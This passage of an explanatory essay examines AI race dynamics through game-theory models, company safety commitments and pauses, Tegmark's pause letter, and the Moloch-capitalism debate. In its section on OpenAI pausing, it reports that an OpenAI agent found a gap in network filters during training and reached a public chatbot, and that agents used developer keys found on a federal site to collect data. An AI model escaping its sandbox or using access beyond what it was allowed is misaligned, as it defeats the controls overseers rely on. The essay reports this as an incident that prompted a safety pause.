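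Boeree's case against racing depends on AI being hard to make safe. She told Topol that if aligning AI were trivially easy, she would want more competition, because everyone would get the benefits sooner. As evidence that it isn't easy, she cites GPT-4, which OpenAI tested for six months and users were misusing within days of its release. This shows that testers miss things, but not that a stronger system would be catastrophic. Boeree makes the more modest claim that, with stakes this high, the builders should have to prove that their systems do what they want.

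The prize may be something other than money. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A company that comes second in a race for customers usually still gets something, but coming second to a government you fear may leave you with nothing.

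Speed and safety have so far competed less than the talk implies. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic (2026) reports that it could do so at reasonable cost. The company doubts that this will last, and cites a RAND report that judged the strictest grade of security against theft by governments "currently not possible". A commenter in the LessWrong thread *AI arms race* suggested that the conflict may also be milder than it looks because an AI may need to be safe in some respects to work at all.

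It is harder to learn from events whether one competitor would achieve nothing by slowing down alone, and whether extra competitors add to the danger. Researchers can study both questions with a mathematical model.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, described such a model in 2013, nine months before Alexander's essay appeared. The journal *AI and Society* printed the paper in 2016.

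In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. "Enmity" is a slightly misleading name, because lost profits, fear of a foreign government, or anything else that makes second place worse would raise *e*.

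The arithmetic is easiest to follow when every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose that enmity is 1 and the best team leads the next by 0.4. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, the runner-up could win by choosing one just below 0.3. That would give the runner-up almost a 30 per cent chance of success, compared with a payoff of zero if the leader won. The leader must therefore lower its safety level to 0.4, where the runner-up could overtake only by abandoning safety altogether. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a close race makes the winner less safe.

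If the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, they all choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety slightly has a slightly better chance of winning, but a slightly higher chance of disaster if it wins. The two effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if μ is at least *en*. In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, *x*, and chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks.

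With μ = 2, the formulas give the following chances of disaster. They are useful for comparing one race with another, but not for predicting a real one.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **2 teams, enmity ½** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **5 teams, enmity ½** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

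Going from two teams to five raises the danger in every column, as the argument in the talk requires. But extra teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and enmity ½, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety in that race and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

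Boeree's complaint about Nadella also has some support here, because halving the enmity among five teams that know only their own capabilities cuts the risk from 67 to 44 per cent. A change of attitude therefore helps more in this race than on Alexander's lake, where a slightly kinder farmer would still switch off the filter.

The model can also show what happens when one team drops out, though Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss it. In a race between at least three teams whose capabilities are public, if the front-runner quits, the runner-up takes the lead. Its lead over the third team is on average no wider than the old front-runner's lead was, so the danger stays the same. If a team behind the top two quits, nothing changes. Only the runner-up can make the race safer by leaving, because that widens the leader's lead. This supports the view that a leading company achieves little by walking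 away. But a leader that stays can use its lead to be safer, and with enmity 1, a team ahead by a full point can choose complete safety.

These teams race once, for a single prize, and a disaster ends everything. The real race differs because companies release a new AI model every few months, so they can learn from small accidents and respond to what their rivals do.

### A rival's strength and a rival's conduct

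Oddly, the danger in the table grows from left to right, as the teams learn more. Two enemies who know nothing run no risk, but two who know both teams' capabilities have a 42 per cent chance of disaster. Boeree suggests nearly the opposite with her doping example, in which a runner cheats because of what they don't know about the others.

The two claims concern different facts. Armstrong and colleagues vary what teams know about capability, which for a runner would mean the other runners' best times. Boeree is concerned with whether the others are keeping to the rules. Learning that a rival is only a hundredth of a second slower gives a runner a new reason to dope, while learning that every rival has passed a reliable drug test may remove an existing reason.

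The chief executive in Boeree's talk is in the second runner's position. An executive with no enmity would be just as happy for a rival to succeed. Such an executive would still cut corners, out of conscience, if their team led by 0.2 and they believed the rival's safety level was only 0.3. At full safety the team would lose, and the world would have a 30 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. At a safety level just below 0.5, the team would win and raise that chance to almost 50 per cent. If inspectors could prove that the rival was at full safety, the executive would gladly return to full safety too. This is therefore an assurance game, which better information solves.

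An executive with enmity 1 is more like the runner who only wants to win. Suppose two equally capable teams have both promised full safety. If one keeps its promise, the other can be sure of winning by lowering its safety to 0.99, which is nearly twice as good as an even chance of winning.

Boeree is therefore right about leaders who would prefer everyone to be careful, but she is right about the others only if cheating has consequences. Knowing a rival's capability also does not always increase the risk. With two teams, enmity ½ and μ = ½, the risk is 78 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if both capabilities are public.

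It is hard in practice to reveal compliance without revealing capability, because anyone who checks whether a model is dangerous also learns what it can do. Armstrong and colleagues mention the reverse problem in a footnote, that secrecy about capability can get in the way of trust. One answer would be an inspector who sees everything and publishes only a verdict on safety. Evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees could fill this role, and Amodei's latest proposals for legislation include them, according to the list in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. At present, the companies advertise their models' test scores with each release, while outsiders struggle to find out how careful the companies have been.

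### What became of the promises

OpenAI had made the most precise promise. In July 2023 it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team that would work out how to control superintelligence. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left less than a year later, in May 2024, and OpenAI broke it up. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". *Fortune* reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to its fifth. OpenAI has continued its safety research, and in 2026 it paused some of its training over safety concerns, but it did not keep the promise that encouraged Boeree.

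DeepMind's credit was for its record in science, especially AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Hill and Stein (2026) recount in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that DeepMind opened hundreds of thousands of predicted structures to researchers in July 2021. When AlphaFold 3 followed in May 2024, DeepMind at first withheld the code. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology (ASBMB), includes the complaint that if DeepMind was worried about biological weapons, it should have said so directly. DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use that November.

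None of this was a commitment to slow down, but Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, once hoped to go slowly. In an interview quoted in Dubach's personal blog post *Do Not Disturb My Circles*, he says his ideal was to approach the last stages of building human-level AI "in a CERN-like way", even if it took a decade or two. Then ChatGPT came out, Google declared a "code red", and he ended up in charge of all its AI, including consumer products. The researcher on the Effective Altruism Forum had in mind a leader like Hassabis, who was willing to go slowly but not free to do so, though Google didn't have to fire him.

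Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the most complicated history. The first version came out in September 2023, weeks before the talk, and set out the safeguards each level of capability would require. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

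At first things went much as Boeree hoped. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union later began to require such frameworks, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the companies' versions as a foundation for those laws. It is hard to say how far this was a race. The British government was asking the companies for safety policies at the time, ahead of its AI summit in November 2023, and a company can write a framework without falling behind its rivals.

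In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, explains the reasoning more fully. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's policy is now based on the same dilemma that the chief executive faces in Boeree's talk. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before the promise had required it to pause.

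People disagree about whether that was a breach. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He admits that it was easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself to them. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its word. Karnofsky is right about the wording, but a promise with that exception gives rivals much less assurance than the promise most people thought Anthropic had made.

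Anthropic also found that a company may not know whether it has reached its own limit, a problem that neither Boeree nor the model accounts for. Its AI models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue confidently that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high, and laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are released before the results arrive. An outside inspector would have the same trouble, and rivals can hardly punish a breach if nobody can establish that it happened.

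The unconditional promise has given way to conditional ones, which apply to models that could take over or dramatically speed up AI research itself.

| What Anthropic knows | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Strong evidence that all rivals with such models, or about to have them, can argue this too | Match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
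| Strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Two of these rules make sense under the model. A team with a long lead can be safe without much risk of losing the race, and a leader without much enmity should choose safety if the others do. The rules don't cover a close race against a careless rival, the case that worried Boeree. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases but doesn't commit to it, and concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case it is in.

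### A race to the top?

By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic wanted AI developers to slow the rate at which their models improve, as well as compete over safeguards. Amodei (2026) argues for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he describes a race to the top as the company's aim from the start. Trent (2026), a blogger who regards the whole episode as marketing, reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed within hours. In October Anthropic said it would produce a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

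On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's (2026) CNN report, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The same day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation and the steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws partly on Reuters, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

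Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days. Comparing that with the 14 days Anthropic will wait on its own shows roughly how much longer it would wait if everyone had to. No farmer on Alexander's lake would make even a comparable sacrifice to the 14-day wait alone, so Anthropic has done more than the strict version of the trap allows, at least for a few weeks.

Anthropic's investors also didn't behave as the talk predicts. Parekh reports that the company's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's prices are weak evidence, and the shares had been falling the week before, but shareholders evidently didn't see a short delay as a disaster.

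Companies have competed to improve on safety measures that are fairly cheap and visible to outsiders, such as published frameworks and filters against weapons questions. OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power was expensive and hard for outsiders to check, and it did not last. Anthropic's promise to pause was public, but keeping it might have made the company fall behind. Boeree's hope is realistic for safeguards that a company can adopt without falling behind, but nobody yet knows whether other companies will also adopt a delay of a few weeks.

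Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that even a long domestic slowdown would not be enough. He and his colleagues believe that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would probably need a deal. Amodei calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, is less willing to accept that the leaders are trapped. In an interview presented by Reed, he points out that the people who would have to coordinate are a few chief executives, a couple of national leaders and perhaps some people in China, rather than an "impersonal sea". A group that small could meet in one room, whereas a thousand farmers might never agree. Irving says the trouble is that the chief executives "only want to do the non-unilateral things".

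## Max Tegmark, the pause letter and a race nobody wins

In 2023 Max Tegmark tried to arrange the kind of joint step that Irving thinks the chief executives would accept. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. That March he organised the institute's open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their largest systems. Explaining the letter on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he blamed the race on Moloch and called it a "suicide race". That is a different kind of trap from the one on Alexander's lake, and a public letter might stop it even though it could do little about the lake.

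### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, came out about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time. The signatories called for a pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key developers. If the companies couldn't agree to one, they wanted governments to step in.

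The pause letter's request concerned a very small pool of developers, though people sometimes remember it as a demand to stop AI research. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explains that other research could continue and that existing products could stay on the market.

The signatories also quoted OpenAI, which had written that at some point the leading developers might need to seek independent review before training new systems and agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The signatories replied, "That point is now."

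More than 30,000 people signed the pause letter, according to The Guardian (2023), including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer* (2023), published by his institute, Mila. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, a few weeks earlier.

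No leading company announced a pause in response. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, so a six-month halt might have delayed his company less than it seemed. But he didn't promise to hold off for any fixed period, and rivals had no way to check what he said.

### Moloch on the Lex Fridman Podcast

Tegmark recorded the interview a few hours before the institute published the letter, and the episode came out in April. About 25 minutes of the conversation are about the letter. The episode's page on the Lex Fridman Podcast site links to Alexander's essay.

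According to an outline of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Max Tegmark*, Tegmark introduced Moloch as a game theory monster that sets people against each other in a race to the bottom. His examples included overfishing and the beauty filters from Boeree's first film. He described the heads of the AI companies as idealists who believe in the technology and can't get out of the race. A chief executive who slowed down alone would lose ground to competitors, and shareholders could replace them. Tegmark therefore wanted public pressure on the whole industry, to give every chief executive an excuse to stop at the same time.

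The six-month pause would give the companies time to agree on safety measures and society time to create better incentives. AI had progressed faster than Tegmark expected, and regulation and safety research more slowly. In a clip from the interview, *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, he says much of the safety research had depended on large language models not reaching human-level AI. Researchers had hoped that developers would need a kind of AI that people could understand, and perhaps one that could prove itself safe. He was "quite confident" that they could still build this kind of AI, but not at the current speed.

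In the same clip he says that Altman and Demis Hassabis both accept that the risks are great and want to slow down once things get frightening, but that Moloch is "forcing them to go a little faster than they're comfortable with". He says Moloch also set social media companies against each other, so none of them could adopt a "less creepy algorithm" without losing revenue to the others.

Tegmark puts less blame on character than Boeree does. He doesn't think some people are born with an evil gene, and says what matters is whether a situation brings out the best or the worst in people. This is closer to the essay than Boeree's cult of war-obsessed parents. In *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan (2023) says he thinks Tegmark should have been talking about capitalism. He also quotes Tegmark's line from the interview, "Moloch is tricking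 us into doing it." Tegmark says the trick is so clever that we have no choice but to fall for it, even though we see it.

That is a fair description of the social media companies. Each gains by making its algorithm more addictive, whatever the others do, and understanding this doesn't help any of them. But elsewhere in the interview Tegmark says that the AI race isn't an arms race, because whoever finishes first may lose control of the AI and suffer along with everybody else. People who understand that have a good reason not to race.

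### When the winner loses too

A small change to the prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. As before, the players get 3 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting now means racing to build a powerful AI, and *q* is the chance that the finished system stays under human control. If it does, the players get their usual points; otherwise everyone loses 100, no matter who built it.

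A player who races alone can expect 5*q* − 100(1 − *q*) points. This is more than the 3 points for holding back together only if *q* is above 103/105, or about 0.98, so racing against a rival who has stopped makes sense only for a player who puts the chance of losing control below about 2 per cent.

The next table gives one player's expected points for several values of *q*. If both hold back, each gets 3 in every row.

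| Chance of keeping control | You race alone | Both race | Only the other races | How sure you must be that the other will hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −47.5 | −49.5 | −50 | 1% |
| 90% | −5.5 | −9.1 | −10 | 10% |
| 95% | −0.25 | −4.05 | −5 | 23% |
| 97% | 1.85 | −2.03 | −3 | 46% |
| 98% | 2.9 | −1.02 | −2 | 91% |
| 99% | 3.95 | −0.01 | −1 | No level is enough |

With a 99 per cent chance of control, this is still a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gets you 3.95 instead of 3 if your rival holds back, and −0.01 instead of −1 if your rival races too.

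With a 90 per cent chance, you would be foolish to race against a rival who has stopped, since you would give up 3 points for an expected loss of 5.5. But if the rival is racing anyway, you face the danger whatever you do, and racing at least gets you a share of any prize. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, which makes this an assurance game, like the stadium where people stand only because others are standing.

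The last column shows how much trust each player needs. At a 90 per cent chance of control, holding back is worthwhile if you think there is at least a 10 per cent chance that your rival will do the same. The required trust rises as the technology gets safer, which is a problem for anyone planning a pause. If six months of research raised the chance of control from 90 to 97 per cent, each side would need to be 46 per cent confident that the other would hold back in order to keep doing so itself. The research would still be worth doing, because each player loses about 2 points in a race at 97 per cent, instead of 9 at 90 per cent.

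All this assumes a second racer adds no danger. Tegmark thinks haste does add danger, and so do Armstrong and colleagues, whose model has teams skimp on safety to get ahead. Suppose the chance of keeping control is 90 per cent with one racer and 89 per cent with two. If your rival races, you lose 10.11 points by joining in and 10 by staying out. The trap disappears, because you do better to stop whatever your rival does.

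Tegmark's account of the chief executives has a problem, because if they fully shared his view of the danger, they would have little reason to race, even against rivals who refused to stop.

Executives may still race because they trust themselves more than their rivals. Suppose two executives are evenly matched in a race, and each puts the chance of keeping control of the AI at 95 per cent if their own company wins and 80 per cent if the other does. Each then needs to be 72 per cent sure that the other will stop before stopping too, compared with 23 per cent if both systems had a 95 per cent chance. The executive in Boeree's talk is in this position, fearing what a less careful company would build. Both executives can act on the belief that they are the safer developer, although at most one of them can be right.

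Shareholders may also see less danger than executives do. Tegmark told Fridman that shareholders don't understand how powerful the technology is or how fast it is advancing. An executive who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of keeping AI under control may work for investors who think the chance is 99 per cent, and those investors can replace the executive.

### What a letter can change

An open letter doesn't help players in a true prisoner's dilemma, because a player who believes the other's promise to stop can get 5 points instead of 3 by racing. Somebody has to punish whoever races, as Steve does when he makes himself King of the Lake. The signatories' request for government action suits this case.

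In an assurance game a letter could be enough, because it can change what people believe. It might convince an executive or investor that the danger is greater than they thought. It might also convince each company that the others are about to stop. The letter has to be public to do that, since a company that privately decides to stop still doesn't know what its rivals have decided. Companies also need a way to check on each other, and the pause has to include everyone who could build the system. If a company needs to be 72 per cent sure that three rivals will all stop, and they decide independently, each has to be about 90 per cent likely to stop.

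Tegmark cites as a precedent the biologists who paused some genetic research in the 1970s because they couldn't predict where it would lead. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists largely complied until attendees at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the following February. The pause lasted about seven months, roughly as long as the one Tegmark wanted for AI.

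But Berg's co-signatories included several of the people most likely to do the experiments, so by signing they also promised to hold off themselves. Most of the 30,000 people who signed the pause letter had no AI work of their own to pause. They could show the AI companies that the public was worried, but they couldn't assure OpenAI that Google would stop. The biologists also depended largely on public grants, and there was not yet much of an industry for them to race in.

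AI developers had already promised to cooperate on safety. In The Last Invention's *The Scouts* (2025), a podcast episode, Tegmark reads out a principle under which developers "should actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards". The presenter names Altman and Dario Amodei among the signatories. He connects the principle with a meeting that Tegmark organised in Puerto Rico in 2015, but it comes from a second meeting, at Asilomar in 2017. This time the people whose cooperation mattered signed, but they raced anyway. The principle doesn't define corner cutting or make anyone responsible for checking for it, so it gave developers little assurance about each other. The signatories may also have thought the danger too small, or the prize too large, for the race to be an assurance game.

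### Disagreement about the odds

With the payoffs in the table, a small disagreement about the danger can matter more than a large one. People who see a 50 per cent or a 5 per cent chance of losing control would all keep to a mutual pause. Someone who sees a 1 per cent chance would also like a mutual pause, but would break it.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. The figure came up when Senator Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese experts to discuss the risks, at an event transcribed by the newsletter Pekingnology. At those odds, a lone racer in the table would expect to lose between 5.5 and 16 points. Tegmark is more pessimistic, and told Fridman he was very confident that developers would lose control of human-level AI if they built it very soon, as a black box they didn't understand. In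 an interview for Epoch TV's *Max Tegmark* (2025), he said that people were "much closer to figuring out how to build this stuff" than how to control it.

The 2 per cent cut-off depends on the payoffs, though, which are only illustrative. If winning alone were worth 50 points instead of 5, a 69 per cent chance of keeping control would be enough for a player to race against a rival who had stopped. Fear of the rival matters too. If coming second meant losing 50 points even when the winner's AI worked as intended, a player with a 90 per cent chance of keeping control would need to be 84 per cent sure that the other would hold back, instead of 10 per cent, to hold back too.

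Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expressed a fear of this kind in response to the Sanders event, writing that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". A government that thinks this way could accept Hinton's odds and race anyway, so winning the argument about *q* might not be enough for Tegmark.

The two subjects also came up when Tegmark debated a ban on superintelligence with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. According to the running order of The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, they spent about 15 minutes on the gap between their estimates of doom and about nine on national security and China.

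### "No company can pause alone"

Six months after the letter, Tegmark told The Guardian that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but were stuck in a race to the bottom, so that "no company can pause alone". He said he hadn't expected the letter to stop them.

These private conversations are weaker evidence than they seem. In both games, every player would prefer everyone stopping to everyone racing, so a leader in either could honestly tell Tegmark that they wanted a pause. It would be more useful to know whether they would stay stopped once they were sure everyone else had stopped. The leaders also had a reason to sound agreeable to the man who had organised the letter.

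Tegmark considered the letter a success anyway. US senators had questioned technology executives, and the British government was about to hold a summit on AI safety. In May hundreds of executives and academics had signed a statement that ranked the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He thought the letter had made it socially acceptable to talk about such fears. That would be progress in an assurance game, because people can't act together on a worry they keep to themselves. But ChatGPT alone had alarmed many people, and the May statement, which Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed, didn't commit its signatories to any action.

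By then Tegmark had dropped the fixed term and wanted developers to hold off on more powerful models until those models could meet agreed safety standards. In October 2025 his institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A condition makes more sense than a fixed term, since six months might pass without anyone becoming safer. But a condition is also harder to agree on, because people who already think the danger is small will say it has been met.

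Tegmark seems to rely on Moloch less than he did. On The Last Invention in November 2025, he told much the same story in ordinary words, saying that the researchers' early ideals had "gradually fallen to competitive pressures". In the same episode, Boeree had adopted his picture of a race that nobody wins, saying that under current conditions America and China were in "a race to who can go off the cliff the fastest".

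### OpenAI stops by itself

In 2026 a company did pause alone. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web during a training run found a gap in the company's network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026) reports.

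According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, OpenAI announced the wider pause only hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. In one case, agents had found developer keys at the Department of Education and used them to collect data, all of it public. In its report, OpenAI gives the network gap as the reason for the pause, but the publicity can't have made it easier to carry on.

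OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and run more security tests on the system. By Condon's count it was the company's second halt in three months. The first came in July, after the disclosure of a cyberattack on the AI start-up Hugging Face. The letter had asked for a pause of at least six months, whether or not there had been an incident. OpenAI set no minimum and could resume once it was satisfied with its safeguards.

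Taken literally, Tegmark's claim that no company can pause alone was wrong, since OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals to agree. But his main point was about a halt long enough for competitors to get ahead, and a pause to repair one fault hardly tests that. It is also hard to tell whether rivals gained anything during the pause, because companies typically go months between major releases.

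OpenAI also had a selfish reason to stop, which the simple game leaves out. A company that pauses can use the time to make its own system safer. In the table, a company with an even chance of winning would gain about 1 point by making its own system two percentage points more likely to stay under control, which is as much as it would lose by dropping out of a race. A short pause to fix a known safety flaw is therefore worthwhile even for a company that expects its rivals to keep going. A six-month pause with no particular flaw to fix is a harder decision, and nobody has yet tried one.

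OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again. By September 2026, Condon notes, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly called for a slowdown, so Tegmark no longer had to rely on what executives told him in private. President Trump had just agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, which could help if the two governments are in an assurance game. But he then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot and meant to stay ahead. A long lead is a good reason to keep racing only if the leader expects to control what it builds; otherwise, the lead gives it time to slow down.

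## What the name blames: capitalism, incentives or people

When Tegmark said that Moloch was forcing the heads of the AI companies to hurry, he could have meant their shareholders, their rivals or the market as a whole. Listeners who blame capitalism want different remedies from those who blame a badly designed rule or a reckless chief executive.

Alexander, Tegmark, Boeree and Daniel Schmachtenberger have each explained how Moloch relates to capitalism. Schmachtenberger is a founding member of the Consilience Project, which tries to improve public discussion of global catastrophic risks. He and Boeree spend about eight minutes on the subject in *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*, a video conversation from March 2023.

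| Speaker | How Moloch relates to capitalism | In the speaker's words |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Capitalism is one case among several | "a big piece", but it "doesn't quite fit" |
| Tegmark | Capitalism has pursued one goal for too long, as a runaway AI would | "the capitalist Moloch" |
| Boeree | Capitalism works well but keeps score badly | "a singular metric" |
| Schmachtenberger | The economic system already behaves like a misaligned superintelligence | a "general autopoietic superintelligence" ("autopoietic" means self-maintaining) |

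### One lake, one owner

Alexander doesn't equate Moloch with capitalism, partly because some of his examples, such as rats and tumours, don't involve money. He also thinks capitalism protects people, up to a point. He imagines an Ethiopian coffee grower in a life-and-death struggle with other growers. The grower can't let the coffee get too bad, or Americans will stop buying it, and can't pay too little, or nobody will come to work. Then somebody discovers a pesticide that raises the yield but makes coffee drinkers ill. The drinkers don't know about it, so the grower uses it. A rare bird living on the land has no protection even before the pesticide, because neither the workers nor the customers are paying for its survival.

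Alexander insists that his argument is different from calling capitalists greedy. Some are greedy, he says, but a generous owner would face the same competition. He thinks Marx understood this very well, though he admits he knows very little about Marx.

The trouble in his lake example comes from the number of owners, and abolishing shareholders wouldn't fix it. If one company bought all thousand fish farms, each filter would cost it $300 a month and save it $1,000, a dollar on every farm. Even an owner who cared only about profit would run every filter and make $700,000 a month, whereas a thousand separate owners end up with nothing. If each farm belonged instead to a workers' cooperative that shared its profits equally among its members, each cooperative would still gain $299 a month by switching off its filter.

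This doesn't mean the profit motive is harmless in general. If the waste flowed downstream to a town instead of staying in the lake, the single company would switch off all its filters and be happy with the result. Critics of capitalism often have cases like this in mind, where the company isn't in a trap and would fight anyone who tried to make it stop polluting.

The essay isn't always careful about this distinction. Alexander says he "saw Moloch" while looking down from a tall building in Las Vegas at what he considers a shameful waste of human ability. He attributes the casinos to a quirk in the brain's reward circuits and patchy regulation, and says the entrepreneur who built Caesar's Palace only carried out what those conditions had already set up. But casino owners profit from gamblers' losses. Rival casinos may be in a trap with each other, but Alexander is shocked mainly by what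 they do to everyone else.

### An optimiser pushed too far

In Tegmark's version, a single system can do harm without any rivals if it pursues a slightly wrong goal for too long. Later in the Fridman interview, he describes someone who sets off for Austin, Texas, in almost the right direction. The traveller gets closer for a while, then passes the city and would eventually leave the solar system. Tegmark thinks free markets have done something similar. They were more efficient than communism and made life better, but they kept going, and people began to ask why they had cut down so much rainforest and why lobbyists had captured the regulators. A powerful AI with a slightly wrong goal would also please everyone at first, so Tegmark treats markets and AI as the same problem.

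*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives the idea some mathematical support. It considers a machine whose owner cares about several things that compete for the same resources, but whose goal includes only some of them. It proves that, under fairly general conditions, a machine that pursues such a goal without limit will eventually drive the owner's welfare as low as it can go.

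Suppose, for example, that a town has 100 hours of work to divide between goods for sale and everything else, such as childcare and clean streets. Its welfare is the square root of the hours spent on goods plus the square root of the hours spent on everything else, so an extra hour of either kind of work matters less when the town already has plenty of it. An optimiser that counts only goods keeps moving hours from everything else into goods.

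| Hours on goods | Hours on everything else | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96 | 11.8 |
| 25 | 75 | 13.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 75 | 25 | 13.7 |
| 96 | 4 | 11.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

By the optimiser's own count every row is better than the one before. For the first half of the process the townspeople agree.

A communist planner can make this mistake as easily as a company can. After the Second World War, Soviet whaling fleets had production targets, and crews earned bonuses for beating them. Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham estimate in *Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014) that the fleets killed nearly 180,000 whales that the Soviet Union never reported. The fleets had no shareholders, and the country had little use for much of what they caught.

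Boeree blames competition combined with a bad measure, profit and loss. On Clearer Thinking she says she loves capitalism in many ways and thinks it has created more prosperity than any other system. Its "fatal flaw", in her view, is that it reduces everything companies do to profit and loss, which leaves out information about the harm they cause. She wants companies to count the harm they now do to nature and to people's minds.

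Her host, Spencer Greenberg, suggested that a social media site could occasionally ask one user in a thousand how they felt about the last few minutes, and use the answers as a second measure. Boeree first thought that sites that didn't ask would outcompete it, but then hoped that users might come to reward a company that took the risk. Her first thought shows why the two problems need separate remedies. With a better measure, a company can see what it is destroying, but it may still lose to competitors if it acts on that information.

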